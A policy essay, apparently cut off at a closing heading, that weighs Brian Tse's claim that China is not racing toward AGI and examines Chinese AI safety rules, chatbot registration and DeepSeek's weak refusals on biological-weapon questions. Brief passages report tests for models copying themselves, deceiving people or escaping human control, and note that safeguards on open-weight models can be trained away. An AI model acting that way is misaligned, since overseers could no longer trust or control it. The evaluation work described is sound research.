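# Brian Tse on whether China is racing toward AGI

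## The race claim and Tse's answer to it

Many American AI executives, investors and officials believe that the United States is in a race with China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. On this view, China will not slow down and does not care about safety, so American restraint would only give China the lead. Brian Tse, founder and CEO of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, thinks this is wrong. He said so in an op-ed for TIME in August 2025, and at greater length in a podcast interview recorded the next month.

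The race claim comes in several versions. In some, the race continues past AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. Kulacki (2025), a critic of this story, describes it in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* as the belief that the winner will dominate the world, so no sacrifice is too great. Others who talk of a race mean something closer to competition for market share.

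### Who made the claim, and what it was for

American worry about an AI race dates from 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article that draws on a forthcoming paper by its author and three colleagues, traces the idea from there. Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg made a milder version of the argument to the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data. He warned that Chinese firms would pull ahead if Congress restricted American work on things like facial recognition.

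Defence contractors found the argument useful too. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was far outspending the United States on AI, and Scale won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. By then a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them.

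As the administration became preoccupied with AGI, three beliefs gave the controls their urgency: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would hold a lasting advantage. The third matters most, because a race is hardly worth abandoning caution for if the loser has much the same technology six months later. Some people who worried about AI's dangers also thought this way. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic began with researchers alarmed at OpenAI's pace, proposed in 2024 that allied democracies scale up quickly while denying rivals the key chips. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the idea of computing power as a choke point first became popular among people working on AI alignment.

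Under Donald Trump, the same claim supported nearly opposite policies. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day he took office, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said R1 proved Trump right, because the order had restricted American companies without considering whether China would do the same. But Sacks also defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. That is a reason to sell chips to China, whereas Biden's team had seen the race as a reason to withhold them.

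Opponents of state AI laws also used the claim. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety. It would also have made them liable if people used their tools to cause "severe harm", as a column in the Taipei Times (2024) noted. A website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster and loosen copyright rules on training data.

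Transformer's article shows who used the argument and who stood to gain, but not that they disbelieved it, and it acknowledges that some were sincere. The claim could also be true even if it is useful to a defence contractor. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy. The article quotes Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia, so it is not wholly independent support for Tse.

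The race argument assumes that regulation makes a country fall behind, and that step looks weak whatever the motives behind the argument. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out, during a dispute over a Trump order on AI, that China had largely caught up with the United States during four years under the world's most burdensome AI rules. Carnegie does not credit the rules with this progress, but the record still counts against the claim that regulation loses races. The smaller gap also strengthens the race claim, though, because a country with a narrow lead will be reluctant to give up any of it for caution. In *As the world debates the risks of AI*, Chan and Castillo (2026) quote the China scholar Samm Sacks, who calls the distance between the two countries' models "narrow and fragile".

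The claim circulates inside the AI companies as well. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, introduced his interview with Tse, *Chinese AI*, by describing a conference in Berkeley. People there, including technical staff from leading developers, argued from premises such as "China will never slow down their AI development". Labenz doubted that the premises would survive scrutiny, so he wanted to hear from someone in Beijing.

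### Tse and Concordia AI

Tse started in AI at Tsinghua University in Beijing, about ten years before the interview. He later became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford, and presented his work at Google DeepMind in London. Around 2019 he advised OpenAI on the release of GPT-2, an early language model. He also served as a senior advisor to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, and wrote the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter, according to GovAI's profile of him. Back in Beijing, he helped the Beijing Academy of AI write one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. He founded Concordia around then.

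Concordia takes part in the committees that set China's national AI standards and advises government bodies. It also helps Chinese AI companies write safety frameworks. With the Shanghai AI Lab, a state-funded research institute, it wrote a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models, and its staff contributed to a companion report that evaluated more than 20 models. The rest of its work is international. It publishes reports in English on AI safety in China, brings Chinese and foreign experts together, and hosted its own safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) records.

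Tse knows people and documents that few English-language commentators know. He also has a stake, because Concordia needs the goodwill of Chinese officials and laboratories, Chinese safety work worth describing, and foreigners willing to cooperate on it. The head of a Beijing organisation could not easily tell an American magazine that China's leaders were being reckless, even if he thought so. Labenz chose his own words carefully when they discussed politically sensitive questions, "given the fact that you're there and I'm here". Some of the evidence in the op-ed also comes from Concordia's own annual report.

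None of this makes Tse wrong, and he also volunteers information that reflects badly on China, which deserves more weight than his reassurances. For instance, he told Labenz that the vast majority of Chinese companies have published no results from tests for the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons.

### What Tse argues

Tse does not set his case out as a list, but it comes apart into three propositions:

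- (a) China's leaders are not organising a sprint to AGI.
- (b) They treat safety as a condition of developing AI.
- (c) So the race is a choice, and the two countries can cooperate.

The op-ed mainly argues (b) and (c). Tse pitched it to an editor at TIME to bring the message of Concordia's new report on AI safety in China to foreign readers. It appeared on 13 August 2025, three weeks after the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan whose first line announces a race for global dominance. Tse (2025) opens *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* with the attitude he wants to refute: "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" He answers that Chinese leaders consider safety a "prerequisite", and supports this with official statements, regulations, technical standards and a growing number of research papers. The U.S. and Chinese governments had last met to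 discuss AI risks in May 2024, and Tse calls the lack of a second meeting a missed opportunity. They have since agreed to restart talks (Concordia AI, 2026).

Tse's best-known piece of evidence is a remark by Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of science and technology, who told the Davos forum in January 2025 that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. But Ding was describing brakes as a condition for going fast, so he could be sincere even if his government were investing heavily in AGI.

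Evidence about safety therefore cannot settle the question of aims. A government could race carefully, putting its best chips and engineers into a single AGI project while testing every model before release. It could also be reckless without racing, if it ignored AGI, cared only about chatbots and factory robots, and let companies release models that help amateurs make pathogens. Testing rules are evidence of how careful China is, while budgets, national plans and the allocation of chips are evidence of what it is trying to build. An American could accept everything Tse says about safety and still fear China as a rival, perhaps more than if it were careless.

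The link between China's aims and cooperation is weaker than the "so" suggests. Countries can cooperate during a race, so cooperation does not depend on China having modest aims. Tse's own example is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onwards while their governments kept building nuclear weapons. Modest aims would not guarantee cooperation either, since two cautious countries that cannot check on each other may both press ahead for fear of what the other is hiding.

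In reply to the worry about secrecy, Tse says that China's best models are mostly open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. He thinks this should build trust because outsiders can examine the models. Chinese companies still strongly favoured open weights in August 2026, according to Business Report's *The US and China diverge on how best to manage AI's growing risks*. Labenz found Tse's argument only "somewhat compelling", rightly noting that a published model reveals little about an unpublished one in some data centre.

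Calling the race a choice also implies that the United States need not run even if China does. An earlier Time essay, linked in Tse's op-ed, gives the reasoning. In a classic arms race, one side could in theory get ahead and win, so a country that stops spending loses. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself, and then rushing can be the losing move. The fear is loss of control, meaning that AI systems act outside human direction in ways people cannot stop or reverse. Tse says that leading Chinese and Western scientists already agree that this is a serious problem. If they are right, each government has a selfish reason to want the other to be careful. The strength of that reason depends on how much safer a slower pace would be and how bad it would be to come second. People who accept the race claim usually think that coming second would be a disaster.

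Tse also thinks the race claim helps to create the race it describes. He told Labenz that the United States could look from Beijing like the country racing for a monopoly, since some of its AI leaders talk of AGI by 2027 and its government restricts chip exports. He finds less "fear and paranoia" in China about the other side, though he does find resentment of the export controls. His view has a little outside support. Samm Sacks, who was in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out, told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting there complained that the plan's first line made life very hard for those in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

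In the interview, Tse tentatively infers China's aims from AI Plus, the government's August 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy, science and public services. He observes that the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. "It seems to me", he says, that China's real race "isn't about beating the US to AGI supremacy" and that the priority is to put AI to work in the economy. He adds that Chinese companies and policymakers discuss AGI dates and finish lines much less than Westerners do. Labenz makes a stronger claim in his introduction, saying that China does not sound like a country racing recklessly toward superintelligence. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", so its use needs careful interpretation.

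Evidence about what Chinese leaders want today bears only indirectly on the claim that "China will never slow down." That claim is a prediction about what China would do if the United States held back, and a country with no interest in racing might still decline to slow down when asked.

Tse concedes that the mainstream of China's commercial AI industry scales up large foundation models and follows Western developments closely. Its companies are pushing ahead on reasoning and AI agents, and they add computing power at every stage from training to use, much as American companies do. The American race is largely a contest between companies, so Chinese companies could be racing toward AGI even if, as Tse says, China's leaders have no plan for a sprint.

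## What China's government and companies are aiming for

AI Plus is the best single guide to what the Chinese government wants from AI, and Tse relies on it heavily. The State Council sent the plan, formally titled *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), to every province and ministry. It covers six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. These include AI-driven crop breeding, virtual teachers, household robots, disaster warnings and help for poorer countries that want their own AI. The State Council wants smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

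These targets concern the use of AI. To meet them, an official needs factories, hospitals and schools to adopt it, and gains little if a laboratory in Beijing gets closer to human-level AI. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that statements from China's top leadership matter because local officials and companies study them to decide where to put their resources. If so, the absence of AGI from the plan matters more than an omission usually would, because few people will pursue a goal that nobody has set for them.

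Still, Tse didn't mention the second half of the plan, which is about inputs. There the State Council wants things that a government pursuing AGI would also want: better AI chips, breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, new model architectures and young researchers exploring AI's "uncharted territories".

### What officials mean by 通用人工智能

After seven months of silence about general AI, the Chinese government mentioned it in the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, published in March 2026. In Euclera's English translation, the government promises to encourage AI agents, robotics and other techniques "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese sentence, reproduced in a LessWrong post titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has no word for "actively". The post's author complains that the most important invention in history got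 less than half a sentence in 140 pages, and suspects that the drafters didn't understand the subject.

Tse's organisation, Concordia, called the phrase the most novel addition to the plan's AI policy in its newsletter, *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), and said it was the first use of the term in a major national document since 2023. It read "exploring pathways" as cautious wording that implies neither an early date nor confidence in any one route. Concordia has reasons to prefer a mild reading, but the Chinese business outlet Caixin also described the government's tone on AI as "remarkably subdued" in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026).

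Two other passages in the Five-Year Plan seem to me more informative than the half-sentence. On giant computing clusters, the government promises only feasibility studies, an early stage for a country sprinting toward AGI. It also promises "unconventional measures" to win decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, but does not list AI models among these priorities. However, in the section on brain science, the government commits to building a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". That is more definite than exploring pathways, though it appears beside research on brain diseases.

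The term 通用人工智能 has been ambiguous since it first appeared at the top level of Chinese politics. In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the 24-member Politburo called for attention to developing it. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* translates the term as "general artificial intelligence". The English report in the state newspaper China Daily, *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), uses "artificial general intelligence", followed by a warning to stay on high alert against risks. An American who quotes the Politburo as endorsing AGI may therefore misunderstand what it meant, even though the quotation matches the state media's translation.

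Officials' next steps suggest the modest meaning. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found a follow-up article in the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, that contrasted 通用人工智能 with specialised AI. The article described systems that can do many different tasks as still at an early stage. The industry ministry then made the term a focus of a funding round, alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse. Its projects aimed at data centres with 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. A newspaper article may not reveal a government's intentions, but a budget that small is hard to read as the start of an AGI project.

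China's leaders still care who is ahead in AI. Gao Wen, a laboratory head who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in the People's Daily in February 2025 that AI was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Two months later, Xi told the Politburo to keep AI strongly oriented toward applications. In the same speech he stressed the importance of achieving superiority in AI, according to the translators' summary of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). These statements are consistent with Tse's claim that the real race is not for "AGI supremacy", but only because his claim is about AGI rather than AI in general.

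### What the money is for

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, came to the same view as Tse by looking at budgets and institutions. They argued in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They found no sign of an investment like the Manhattan Project. They also report that most of China's influential policy advisers think current methods are promising but probably insufficient for AGI, and that China's top leaders have never made AGI a national target. They see an AGI race only between American companies, which they say use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it.

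Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to a House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He thinks China is racing instead to build cheaper and more efficient models, to spread the use of AI, and to develop robots. By his figures, Alibaba, one of the largest investors in Chinese AI, plans to spend a little over $53 billion in three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average per company of about nine times Alibaba's annual rate.

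Public money doesn't close the gap. The largest commitment ChinaTalk discusses is a Bank of China programme of one trillion yuan, or about $140 billion, over five years. That is less than a quarter of what the four American companies plan to spend in one year, and it has to cover robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as models and computing centres. The American spending isn't all aimed at AGI either, since much of it buys data centres that serve paying customers today.

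The Chinese state can mobilise for a technology it considers essential. Chan calls its drive for a self-sufficient chip industry "Manhattan Project-like". Nothing comparable exists for AGI, which suggests that China is not sprinting towards it. But an AGI project would need chips more than anything else, so a patient government that wanted AGI might well start there. ChinaTalk answers that ordinary economic and military reasons would justify the chip programme anyway. That is true, but the programme could still be a first step towards AGI.

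### The institutes in Beijing and Wuhan

The best evidence against Tse comes from researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who read Chinese sources closely and believe the race is real. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) write that China's companies, research institutes and national government share the goal of building AGI. They argue that Americans miss this because they look only for large language models, while China's state-funded institutes are also trying a different route to AGI.

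Wuhan is their main case. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the technology company Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI". The next year researchers from Peking University set up a second institute in the same zone. Its chief scientist is Zhu Songchun, a former UCLA professor who also founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Zhu thinks a system has to act in a real or simulated world, guided by built-in values, before it can become generally intelligent. His team is therefore building a "large-scale social simulator", which models a population of millions so that officials can test policies and monitor the movement of people. The developers expect such systems to learn more as more of Wuhan's life passes through them, and they expect AGI to emerge eventually from this cycle.

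I think Chan's flat denial goes too far, because the Chinese state pays for some research whose stated aim is AGI. The translation problem applies here too, since CSET translates the same Chinese words as "general artificial intelligence" in the name of the Wuhan platform and as "AGI" in the description of its purpose. But translation doesn't account for all the evidence. The platform predates ChatGPT by eighteen months, so its founders weren't just borrowing a fashionable word for chatbots, and Zhu plainly means a machine that can reason and plan for itself. The National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, has a guide for AGI research that covers simulations of this kind. Tse mentioned Zhu's Beijing institute to Labenz as one of several Chinese approaches to advanced AI.

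This doesn't show that the state is racing toward AGI. The Wuhan AI Computing Center had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. If that figure refers to the 16-bit arithmetic usual in AI, it is roughly the output of 400 Nvidia H100 chips, and American companies train models on many thousands. Hannas and colleagues' main argument is that China may not need that much computing power, and they would point out that DeepSeek did well with less. They may be right, and if so, comparisons of spending are much weaker evidence than Chan supposes. But nobody has yet shown that a simulated city produces general intelligence, and a government that funds several unproven approaches on modest budgets seems to be supporting basic science more than racing.

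### What the companies want

Chinese companies speak much more openly about AGI. ChinaTalk's article, from early 2025, is a debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing, and a "Skeptic", and the Believer's case is strongest on this subject. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, calls AGI the company's ultimate goal. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, talks about superintelligence and about leading the world. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, thinks AGI is the only thing worth doing in the next ten years.

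Wu's reasoning is a problem for one of Tse's arguments. Tse told Labenz that Chinese entrepreneurs care more about technological self-sufficiency, useful applications and profit than about AGI. Wu argues that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so a machine able to do most of what people do would create the world's largest industry. He sees AGI itself as the profitable application, so a company that talks about revenue may still be building AGI.

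The companies don't all agree about AGI. Robin Li, who runs Baidu, thought the most powerful AI of the time was far from AGI, and the start-up 01.AI backed away from building foundation models. Those that did want AGI had trouble paying for it. Moonshot had raised $1 billion from Alibaba, while Microsoft had put $14 billion into OpenAI. Liang complained that Chinese investors want quick returns.

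ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic won the debate, especially on government policy, and added that "Is China racing to AGI?" is a bad question because it treats the country as one actor. Some founders want AGI, while officials want practical results and are willing to make companies wait for approval. Baidu showed its chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for regulators to finish their rules and license it. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Liang met Xi and the premier, Li Qiang. In his annual work report that spring, Li promised wider use of large models and more AI in phones and computers, but no AGI project.

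The distinction between state and companies is a good defence of Tse's proposition about China's leaders. But an American who fears coming second to a Chinese AGI will not care much whether Alibaba or a ministry built it, because the government could take control of the system afterwards. It is somewhat reassuring that the ambitious companies are behind. Chan estimates that the best Chinese models are several months or more behind the American ones, and says their makers are short of both chips and capital.

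### Short of chips, or short of will?

The obvious objection to everything above is that China may not be sprinting toward AGI because that shortage prevents it. The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate thinks Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if American export controls let them. The Skeptic answers that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but scattered them across small data centres that often stand half idle. On this view, China lacks belief in AGI rather than chips, since anyone who believed in it would have put the chips together. Chan thinks necessity and policy both play a part.

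One way to separate them is to look for cases where China could have had more chips and chose not to, as with Nvidia's H20. Nvidia designed the chip to fall just within the American limits on sales to China. Washington blocked it anyway, and later the Trump administration allowed sales in return for a share of the revenue. By then the Chinese government didn't want it. In his introduction to the interview, Labenz took this as evidence against the race claim, reasoning that a country in an all-out race to AGI would buy every chip it could get.

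Tse instead attributed the refusal partly to Chinese regulators' suspicion that the H20 might contain back doors for tracking it or shutting it down from abroad. He also thought China was growing confident in its own chips and did not want to depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off again. Huawei had just announced a cluster that would use more than 500,000 of its own processors. Labenz asked why China would not buy American chips while building its own industry, since Western analysts expected Nvidia and its manufacturing partner TSMC to produce over ten times as many chips as China for the next five years. Tse replied that China has electricity to spare, so it can make up for weaker chips by running more of them, and that its companies are learning to train models with less computing power.

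Tse's explanation weakens the inference that Labenz drew. A government that turns down foreign chips to protect its own chip industry may be preparing for a longer race, with equipment that nobody can take away. The refusal is still evidence against a short race, because anyone who expected AGI by 2027, and a permanent advantage for the winner, would be foolish to give up computing power in 2025 to gain independence in 2030.

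Later events fit this reading. Chan reports in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that when the United States relaxed its controls on the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip, Beijing limited imports of that too, to favour domestic producers. Complaints about quality can hardly explain this second refusal. The import limits also suggest that the state and its companies want different things, since Beijing would not need to restrict a chip that no company was trying to buy.

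I think China's leaders don't currently want to sprint toward AGI, and that the chip shortage isn't the only reason they aren't doing so. But their restraint during the shortage is a poor guide to what they will do if chips become plentiful. Chinese chipmakers hope to increase advanced production fivefold within a year or two, according to Chan, and Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026. If they succeed, China's leaders will for the first time have to choose whether to sprint.

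### Could there be a secret project?

All of this evidence concerns what China does in public, and a suspicious American official could accept it and still worry about a hidden programme. When Labenz raised that worry, Tse called it out of touch with how AI development works. He cited the open weights, and said that private companies build the most advanced systems in both countries and that there are only a few hundred top researchers worldwide, most of whom know each other.

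The argument about private companies is the weakest. Tse said earlier in the interview that technology and policy circles in Chinese cities are "quite intertwined", more so than Silicon Valley and Washington. A private company that works closely with officials could run a confidential project for them. The argument about researchers is better, because a serious secret project would need many of the same few hundred people, and colleagues abroad would notice if they stopped publishing. Every Chinese laboratory is also short of chips, and a hidden cluster of 100,000 processors would use up more than an eighth of Huawei's planned output for 2026. Someone could build such a cluster, but it would be expensive and hard to keep secret.

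Labenz's objection about unpublished models stands, though he thought the worry applied about equally to both countries, since people in Beijing can't see what OpenAI has in its data centres either. Open weights are still useful evidence, because it would be strange for a government determined to gain a decisive lead to let its companies give their best published work to American competitors for free.

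That evidence may be getting weaker. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the heads of Chinese laboratories said the government was not pressing them to close their models. But there were already reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) warned the agreement on open weights might be less durable than the laboratories believed.

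Tse told Labenz that Chinese policy documents already mention the risk that people will misuse open models. A government could limit exports for that reason alone, so such restrictions would not prove that China had something to hide. But if a Chinese company then released no new model for a while, outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it had nothing to release or the government had told it to wait.

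## How much attention China pays to AI safety

Tse's proposition (b) is that China's leaders treat safety as a condition of developing AI, and he can point to plenty of speeches, regulation and research as evidence. One difficulty with this evidence is that the Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security". An official who calls for AI 安全 may be worried about a model that helps someone make a pathogen, or about a chatbot that contradicts the government's position on Taiwan. Only the first worry falls under frontier AI safety, which deals with severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models.

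### What the leaders have said

At the Third Plenum in 2024, one of the most important public meetings in Chinese politics, the Communist Party's leaders called for an oversight system to ensure the safety of AI. In February 2025 the government added AI risks to its national emergency response plan, which also covers cyberattacks and natural disasters. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that this shows officials don't see AI simply as a problem of content control. That seems right, since a government wouldn't normally use an emergency plan to control what chatbots say about politics.

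Two months later, at the Politburo's study session on AI, Xi spoke of "unprecedented" risks. The official summary described a sequence of monitoring the technology, giving early warning and responding to emergencies, which Tse found much more detailed than earlier high-level statements. But Xi also stressed applications and superiority at the same session. Like Ding Xuexiang's remark about brakes, the summary presents safety and speed as going together, and Tse agrees that Chinese policy documents don't treat the two as a trade-off. The documents therefore give little idea of what China would do if it had to choose between them.

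Labenz questioned whether such statements matter, since the White House also holds meetings on AI and often nothing follows. Tse answered that officials and companies in China look to these statements for guidance, and that the direction they set can last for many years, whereas an American president can cancel a predecessor's executive order. His best example is pollution. Local leaders used to concentrate on economic growth because the central government judged them on it. When it began judging them on environmental measures too, Beijing's air improved.

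By that standard, AI safety still falls short. Air quality improved once officials' careers depended on it, but Tse gave no sign that anyone's promotion depends on preventing an AI catastrophe. When Labenz asked what local governments were doing about safety, Tse described test zones for self-driving cars and a Shanghai consortium on labelling AI-generated content. More encouragingly, several academics who worry about catastrophic risk have briefed the Politburo directly. But follow-up to the emergency plan has been limited. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, a standards body issued guidelines for AI emergencies that mention frontier risks only briefly, and a revised Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI that imposes no new requirements.

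### What a chatbot has to pass

The binding rules are much tougher. A company must register a chatbot before releasing it to the Chinese public. The company first tests the model against a national standard with 31 categories of risk. Then it creates accounts for the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, so that officials can question the model. If they don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and officials test it again, sometimes for several rounds. Tse says the authorities must accept at least 96% of the model's answers to a set list of questions. The first draft of the rules required almost perfect truthfulness, but the government relaxed that requirement after companies objected that it was technically impossible. Companies had filed more than 500 systems and versions by September 2025.

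Labenz considered this stronger than any American requirement, and as a procedure it was, but it also tests for political content. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, found that the 31 categories begin with violations of "core socialist values", such as "undermining national unity". Companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. In one set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power. The China Media Project also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recited the government's efforts on behalf of ethnic cultures and recommended nothing, while Alibaba's named a few programmes along with official ones.

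The China Media Project acknowledges that some of the categories match international concerns and protect ordinary users. But Tse gives stronger evidence that they leave out the severe risks. He said that most Chinese companies publish no tests for loss of control or for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons because they aim their safety work at the 31 categories, and the burden of complying makes them less willing to do more. A model could pass registration without anyone checking whether it would help with a bioweapon. Strict rules about speech may make such checks less likely, because the same engineers have to satisfy the censors first.

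Two figures in Tse's op-ed look less impressive because they don't specifically measure attention to the risks that worry Americans. Tse writes that regulators had recently removed over 3,500 "non-compliant" AI products from the market. This shows that regulators enforce their rules, but Tse knew of no binding rule on catastrophic risks, so the products are unlikely to have been removed for breaking one. He also writes that China issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined. The standard with the 31 categories came out in those same months, so the count mixes political control with the kind of safety Americans worry about.

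The rules also exempt models that a company uses only for internal research or sells only to other businesses. This makes sense for censorship, since the public doesn't interact with these models. But it leaves a serious gap in guarding against loss of control, because a company may use its most capable system for its own research for months before releasing it to any customer.

Tse's best reply is that China's regulatory system can be adapted. A regulator that already tests models before release could add bioweapons to the list of things it tests for, whereas Washington had no such list. But when the Chinese government made a new binding rule in 2026, it banned virtual partners for children. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes that ban and a 90-page report by TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, on the dangers of AI agents.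 The report deals mostly with near-term problems and is not binding.

TC260 now has a working group on AI safety. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the group's chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, and one of the vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. If severe risks are added to the registration tests, people like these will probably write the standards.

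### What researchers and companies do

Chinese researchers have moved faster than the regulators. Concordia's annual *State of AI Safety in China* reports cover policy, companies, public opinion and research. For research, they count technical papers on frontier safety and the groups that write them. The 2025 edition identified about 31 groups, with the most in Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, and found that the number of papers had more than doubled in a year. That is good evidence of interest among Chinese scientists, though it is weak evidence of what DeepSeek or Alibaba does before releasing a model.

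Concordia's framework with the Shanghai AI Lab is more practical. It defines red lines, which are outcomes no developer should allow, and yellow lines, which serve as early warnings. A model that stays below the yellow lines can be released with routine monitoring, while one that crosses them needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. For the companion report, researchers tested whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, among other risks. To assess loss of control, they tested whether a model could copy itself, would deceive people, or might carry out AI research that nobody controlled. A February update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), extended the work to agents interacting on Moltbook, a social network for AI systems. Labenz said that with the names removed, he couldn't have guessed which country the framework came from.

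In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI safety. Some Western analysts took it as a sign of agreement on catastrophic risks. The China Media Project is more skeptical, because ten of the seventeen also contributed to the standard with the 31 categories. This shows that the companies, like their government, hold several ideas of safety at once.

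China also has a body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, that it presents as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment dates its launch to February 2025. The association hosted the first plenary on safety at the World AI Conference that July, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, find that the association has attracted leading experts but faces obstacles to gaining the influence it seeks.

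The clearest official view of loss of control comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), another state-affiliated think tank. In its November 2025 safety report, CAICT accepted that AGI could escape human control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. This is awkward for Tse because it puts his first two propositions in tension. Chinese policy advisers mostly doubt that current methods will lead to AGI, which gives them good reason not to sprint towards it, but also reason not to worry much about losing control of it. If they came to believe that current methods would lead to AGI, they might become both more cautious and more ambitious.

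CAICT has since added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to one of its benchmarks. But according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT invites rather than orders eligible companies to register for its safety assessments.

### The dispute over DeepSeek

Labenz pressed Tse on DeepSeek's R1. He recalled Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying that the model was rather willing to help with questions about biological weapons, and that it was worse at refusing them than any other model Anthropic had tested. Amodei runs a competitor and wants to deny China advanced chips, but neither fact is a reason to think the test was wrong.

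Tse didn't deny it. He offered his explanation about regulation, then cited a peer-reviewed article on R1 that DeepSeek had just published in Nature. In it, the company rated R1's safety as generally comparable to that of other models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and admitted that anyone can weaken an open-weight model's protections by training it further. Tse also cited Concordia's own tests with SOSBench-Bio, a set of harmful biology questions. DeepSeek's V3 model had refused only about 11% of them, but V3.1, released some months later, was around the median for the models tested.

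The first of those figures largely supports Amodei's complaint, and the improvement since then is real. But the median is a low standard. Concordia reports in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* that only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the questions in this test, so the median model failed to refuse at least one in five. Tse also argued that nobody should judge a company on a single narrow measure, because AI poses many other risks. This is his weakest reply, because few of those other risks could kill as many people.

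Refusal rates are less meaningful for open-weight models, since users can train the refusals away. By June 2026 at least seven Chinese developers were releasing highly capable open-weight models, according to *Red Lines* (2026), an American think-tank report that treats them as a threat to US security. As one remedy, TC260 recommended in its 2025 governance framework that developers remove hazardous knowledge from the training data so that the model never learns it. Tse thought this promising but said the recommendation wasn't binding.

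### What Concordia's monitoring found

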